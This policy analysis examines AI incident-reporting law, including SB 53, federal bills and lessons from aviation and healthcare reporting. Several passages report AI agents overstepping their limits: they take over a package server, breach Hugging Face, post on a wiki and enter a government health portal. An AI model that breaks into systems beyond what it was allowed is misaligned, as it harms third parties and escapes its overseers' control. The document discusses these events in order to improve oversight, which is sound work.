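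The convention also deals with an easier question than AI incidents may raise. After Chernobyl, other governments wanted to know what had been released and where the wind would take it, and nobody suspected the Soviet Union of causing the accident deliberately. With an intrusion by an AI agent, the main dispute may be whether someone intended it, and a notice from the suspected government cannot settle that by itself.

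The convention permits but does not require countries to give notice of accidents with nuclear weapons. The drafters of an AI convention would probably face demands for a similar exception for military and intelligence systems. With that exception, a government that had launched an attack could stay silent without breaking the agreement. Its rivals would have to guess whether the silence meant a secret operation or an accident that a company had not yet noticed.

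## What changes would make the reports better evidence?

Hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants were filing incident reports long before any AI developer had to, so there is some evidence about which designs work. To gather it, Wei and Heim chose nine American industries with established reporting systems, used research on those industries to identify seven dimensions on which the systems differ, and then classified individual systems on those dimensions. They were writing before California passed SB 53, so the last column of this table is an interpretation of that law using their dimensions.

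| Dimension | Options | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning, or accountability for harm | Mainly learning, with fines for large developers that fail to report |
| Who submits and receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | Developers and the public report to Cal OES |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and security |
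| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly harm, plus one kind of near miss |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for the public |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Cal OES may share it with other officials, and summarises all reports once a year |

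In the fourth row, a hazard is a flaw in a system, and a situation arises when that flaw meets the outside world.

Wei and Heim left out incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, and they did not weigh the benefits of reporting against its costs. The industries they studied, such as dams, also differ from AI in an important way, because investigators of an AI incident may have to ask whether the system acted deliberately.

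### What other industries learned

In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18 per cent caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. A system that collected only cases of major harm would have missed more than 99 per cent of these incidents. The proportions for AI agents may be quite different, but a law that mostly covers incidents causing injury will probably still miss most of the useful cases.

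Industries usually require reports of severe harm and leave near misses to voluntary systems. Researchers broadly agree that nobody should punish a company or worker for reporting their own near miss.

There is some evidence from cybersecurity that mandatory reporting works and that loopholes weaken it. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies relied on the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key and could read the data. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. SB 53 has a similar loophole, because it doesn't require developers to report the theft of a model that has not yet hurt anyone.

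The most admired voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports from pilots and other aviation staff since 1975. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. NASA anonymises the reports, and the FAA generally cannot use them to punish anyone. The railway regulator copied the arrangement, including NASA's role, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as much as airlines, because the developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, barely exist in the AI industry.

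The aviation system's reports also contain no names, which makes attribution harder. A government that wants both to learn from incidents and to trace attackers probably needs a protected channel for near misses and a mandatory one whose reports identify the developer, the model and the affected organisation.

Who receives the reports also matters. Wei and Heim found that agencies without regulatory powers tend to earn more trust, because they cannot penalise the people who report to them. Developers get little of the reassurance that NASA gives pilots, because developers' reports can reach the state attorneys general who enforce the laws.

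Aviation also shows the value of hearing about one event from several people. One study estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's databases. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added information to another 7 per cent that others had also submitted. The equivalent for AI would be reports from victims and from the companies that host agents. A European Commission poll suggests that such reports are unlikely to reach a state portal unprompted. Of consumers with a product problem, 81 per cent told the retailer or service provider and only 10 per cent told a government agency.

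### Which step to repair first

Six steps lead from event to evidence: detection, classification, reporting, assessment, passing on and action. Any of them can fail, and the weakest limits the value of improving the others. If developers classified only one dangerous event in ten as reportable, and every other step worked nine times in ten, about 6 per cent of events would pass all six steps. Perfecting the five steps other than classification would raise that to only 10 per cent, but classifying events correctly nine times in ten would raise it to 53 per cent.

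These figures are invented, but classification does look like the weakest step in California, since even Cal OES thought the Hugging Face breach fell outside the law. The main proposals of 2026 would fix different steps.

| Proposal | Proposed by | Step it would mainly repair |
|---|---|---|
| Report dangerous events before anyone is hurt | Arnold and Llerena | Classification |
| Monitor models during training and testing | OpenAI | Detection |
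| Send a short notice first and a full report later | Arnold and Llerena | Reporting |
| Let officials write rules and investigate | Arnold and Llerena | Classification and assessment |
| Have independent bodies check developers | California Government Operations Agency | Detection and classification |
| Let the state order an emergency shutdown | California Government Operations Agency | Action |
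| Plan how to triage reports | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Assessment and passing on |
| Put government evaluators inside developers | Sponsors of the federal SAFE AI Act | Detection and classification |

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report the theft of a model or the loss of control over one even if it has harmed nobody. They would also make the list of reportable events much longer, to cover whatever is most likely to change what the government or the public believes about AI risk. That could include surprising behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. The states' current forms take little effort to fill in, so Arnold and Llerena think lawmakers can use a broad list for them and reserve the narrow categories for disclosures that require more work.

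One objection to a lower reporting threshold is that officials would receive more reports than they could review. Cal OES has said that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, and Wei and Heim warn that too low a threshold can overwhelm a reporting system. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched billions of training and evaluation runs. If one run in a million contained something reportable, a billion runs would produce a thousand reports.

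The reports would be better evidence if developers counted each cause once instead of counting every run. When hundreds of agents exploit the same weakness in a package server, one report is enough. The EU's Code of Practice already lets a developer cover similar incidents in a single report.

Vague requirements are a harder problem. A developer could say that an event taught it nothing new, and OpenAI did regard its agents' takeover of a German wiki as one more example of a known kind of misbehaviour. Wei and Heim report that when the road safety regulator's requirements were unclear, American carmakers denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers and argued that the problems were unrelated to safety. One carmaker later recalled its cars for the faults the regulator had identified.

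A list of specific events, like the one in New York's original bill, would be easier to enforce than a general test of what is informative. It would also go out of date sooner, which is one reason Arnold and Llerena want officials to be able to revise it.

### OpenAI's request

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potentially serious incidents. These changes would help developers detect incidents, which no American state law directly requires them to do, and would settle whether a model can be a "frontier model" before its training is complete.

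However, OpenAI's proposal would have developers watch for only one kind of incident, behaviour with the potential to "bypass a third party's security controls and compromise the third party's confidential information". The behaviour must have the potential to do both. This table shows how that definition and Arnold and Llerena's broader approach apply to four events of 2026.

| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's wording | Arnold and Llerena's approach |
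|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over OpenAI's own package server | Unclear | No, because OpenAI is not a third party | Yes, as a security failure |
| Agents breach Hugging Face | Disputed; Cal OES thought not | Yes | Yes |
| Agents post on a German wiki | Probably not | Probably not, because nothing confidential was at risk | Yes, as a failure of controls |
| An agent enters Australia's Medicare portal | Probably not | Yes, because it took non-public data | Yes |

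The wording would have covered both serious break-ins, and a developer would find it fairly easy to apply. But it would not have covered the takeover of the package server, which was the best early warning of the Hugging Face breach. It also would not cover an agent that shut down a railway's signals without reading any private files.

Some people suspect that large companies ask for rules because their smaller rivals cannot afford them. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells systems for controlling AI, said the added expense could become a regulatory "moat" around established developers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself told Governor Newsom in 2025, when it was arguing for fewer state rules, that large firms could absorb compliance costs and "early-stage teams often cannot".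 It now says its own stronger safeguards for training and testing have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The suspicion applies more strongly to monitoring than to reporting. Monitoring takes engineers and computing power every day, while reporting takes work only when there is an incident. SB 53's computing threshold also excludes nearly all start-ups, though the cost could still burden a few well-funded newcomers with little revenue. Kimura himself accepted that the rules might both help OpenAI and be necessary.

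### A short notice, then a full report

After learning of the Medicare breach, OpenAI waited 29 days to tell Australia because it wanted to explain the breach fully. A two-stage reporting duty, like the one Arnold and Llerena suggest, would have removed that reason for waiting. Wei and Heim think staged reports may suit the most severe cases, since officials can use the first report to decide whether they need to respond.

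The first notice could include only the time of the event, the model, the organisations whose systems the model reached and a contact person.

Arnold and Llerena would relax the reporting deadlines for many events, including breaches like the one at Hugging Face. Longer deadlines make sense for learning about risk, but less sense for identifying an attacker. Hugging Face had told law enforcement about an unidentified intruder by 16 July, so any official trying to trace it needed the developer's name that week. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. Like the aviation reports, these would be no use for identifying an attacker.

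### Powers to write rules and investigate

Legislatures can't predict every fact that officials will need after a new kind of incident. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have narrow authority to adjust what developers must report, and powers to investigate details that the reporting forms don't cover. The rules could also stop requiring reports of events that officials come to understand well. Cal OES currently has no such authority.

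California's attorney general can already compel answers. Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about the security of its models and the risks they pose, Duball reported on 2 October 2026 in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Like Alabama's subpoena, this one was possible only because the Hugging Face breach was already public, and it came more than two months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

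A company may also be less candid with investigators who can punish it. Wei and Heim cite research showing that firms sometimes keep fewer records when they expect an opponent to use them in court. In one survey, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to file an incident report if the law protected it from discovery in lawsuits.

Air accident investigation suggests a way round this. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but has no regulatory authority, and it lets outside experts and the companies involved take part. Wei and Heim write that participation has made the process more collaborative, because it gives companies access to information about the incident. A similar board for AI could examine a developer's logs without deciding whether to fine the developer. It would need the legal right to demand those logs. Otherwise it would depend on the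 developer's permission, as METR did at OpenAI.

### California's November proposals

In September 2026 Governor Newsom of California rejected a tougher AI bill and instead ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he released the resulting recommendations on 18 November and called them a blueprint for legislation. They include expanded incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations after consulting four outside experts and the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

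How much the expanded duty would help depends on its wording. Charlie Bullock is senior policy director at LawAI, which published Arnold and Llerena's article. On a quick first read, he called the reporting proposals "very close to what I would've recommended", but he added that a lot depends on the details of the legislation. His comment appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of praise, so it doesn't show what opponents think.

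The recommendations on oversight could matter as much as those on reporting. Independent organisations would test and verify developers' work during training, development and deployment. California had already passed a law, SB 813, that sets up a framework for them. A verifier present during a test might notice an escaped agent that the developer had overlooked, and could challenge a decision that the event was not reportable.

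Whether verification makes the reports better evidence depends on the verifier's independence. Bullock notes that the recommendations leave the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers. If developers do both, a verifier that wants its contract renewed has a reason to agree that a borderline event did not count as a reportable incident.

The agency would also treat a company as a large developer if it invests heavily in AI research, whatever its revenue. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI, welcomed this change. The change would close the gap that lets a rich company with little revenue ignore the reporting duty without risking a fine, but it would add to the costs that Kimura worries about.

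The shutdown power would let officials act on a report by ordering a developer to shut down a dangerous system if the developer refused to contain it. But the order would have to name a developer, so officials could not use the power until they knew whose model was, for example, attacking a hospital. They also could not use it against a model that a criminal had downloaded and was running on his own machines.

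Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, would be the governor to carry this out. He has promised to work with the legislature from January 2027 to put "full incident reporting" into law. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) thought it very possible that California would pass these or similar measures early in the year.

### Sorting the reports

If the law covers more events, somebody has to decide which reports to read first. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the paper, now works at Cal OES.

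Governments could divide the work of handling reports as they do in other industries. Wei and Heim found that national and international systems concentrate on incidents that are severe, might escalate or hold lessons for a whole industry, and leave the rest to local systems. SB 53 has no equivalent of the National Response Center, a single contact point run by the US Coast Guard that sends each report to the right agency. The center sends reports of railway accidents to the railway regulator and reports of chemical spills to the Environmental Protection Agency.

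If the purpose is attribution, the office should first check whether anyone has reported an unexplained intrusion at around the same time, rather than sort reports by severity alone. A severity scale would have ranked the takeover of OpenAI's package server near the bottom because nobody was hurt, although it would have been the best lead in the Hugging Face case. The office would need to see victims' reports as well as developers', and victims of hacking often report to the FBI or a federal cybersecurity agency.

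### The federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that were before Congress by early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and establish a system for evaluating advanced models.

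The SAFE AI Act would change incident evidence the most, because its federal evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally. These evaluators would already know about unreleased models, such as the OpenAI prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach, so an agency facing an unfamiliar intruder could ask them whether they recognised it. Under FRONTIER and MONITOR, independent organisations would do the testing, and the government would learn about models second-hand.

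Another part of the SAFE AI Act might make reports less reliable. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer would have a financial reason to blame a customer, because an attack that a customer ordered might not count as the model's unintended action. Liability would also give developers a strong reason to prevent unintended attacks, and prevention may well be worth more than candid reports. But officials would have to insist on seeing the model's instructions before accepting a developer's claim of misuse.

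The main difficulty is time, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. It was also the only one of the three with a Republican backer. External safety auditors may be in place sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire them.

### The burden of overlapping laws

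None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws, so developers could have to report the same incident to the federal government, three states and the EU. Cybersecurity rules already overlap. Wei and Heim cite a federal count of at least 45 reporting requirements run by 22 American agencies, and some of those requirements duplicate one another. Overlapping requirements waste companies' time and weaken the evidence, because officials cannot easily combine reports that use different categories.

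The California, New York and Illinois laws currently share a definition of a critical safety incident and almost the same form. If California alone broadened its definition, developers would have to test each event against two standards, and an incident reportable in California might not be reportable in the other two states. New York and Illinois could solve this problem by copying the new definition, as they did the current one.

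The states could reduce the burden on developers without collecting less information by accepting one form through one portal, with the shortest of their three deadlines, and giving each incident a shared reference number. Developers would file once, and officials in different states could recognize reports of the same event, which is hard to do from four short answers that do not have to name the model.
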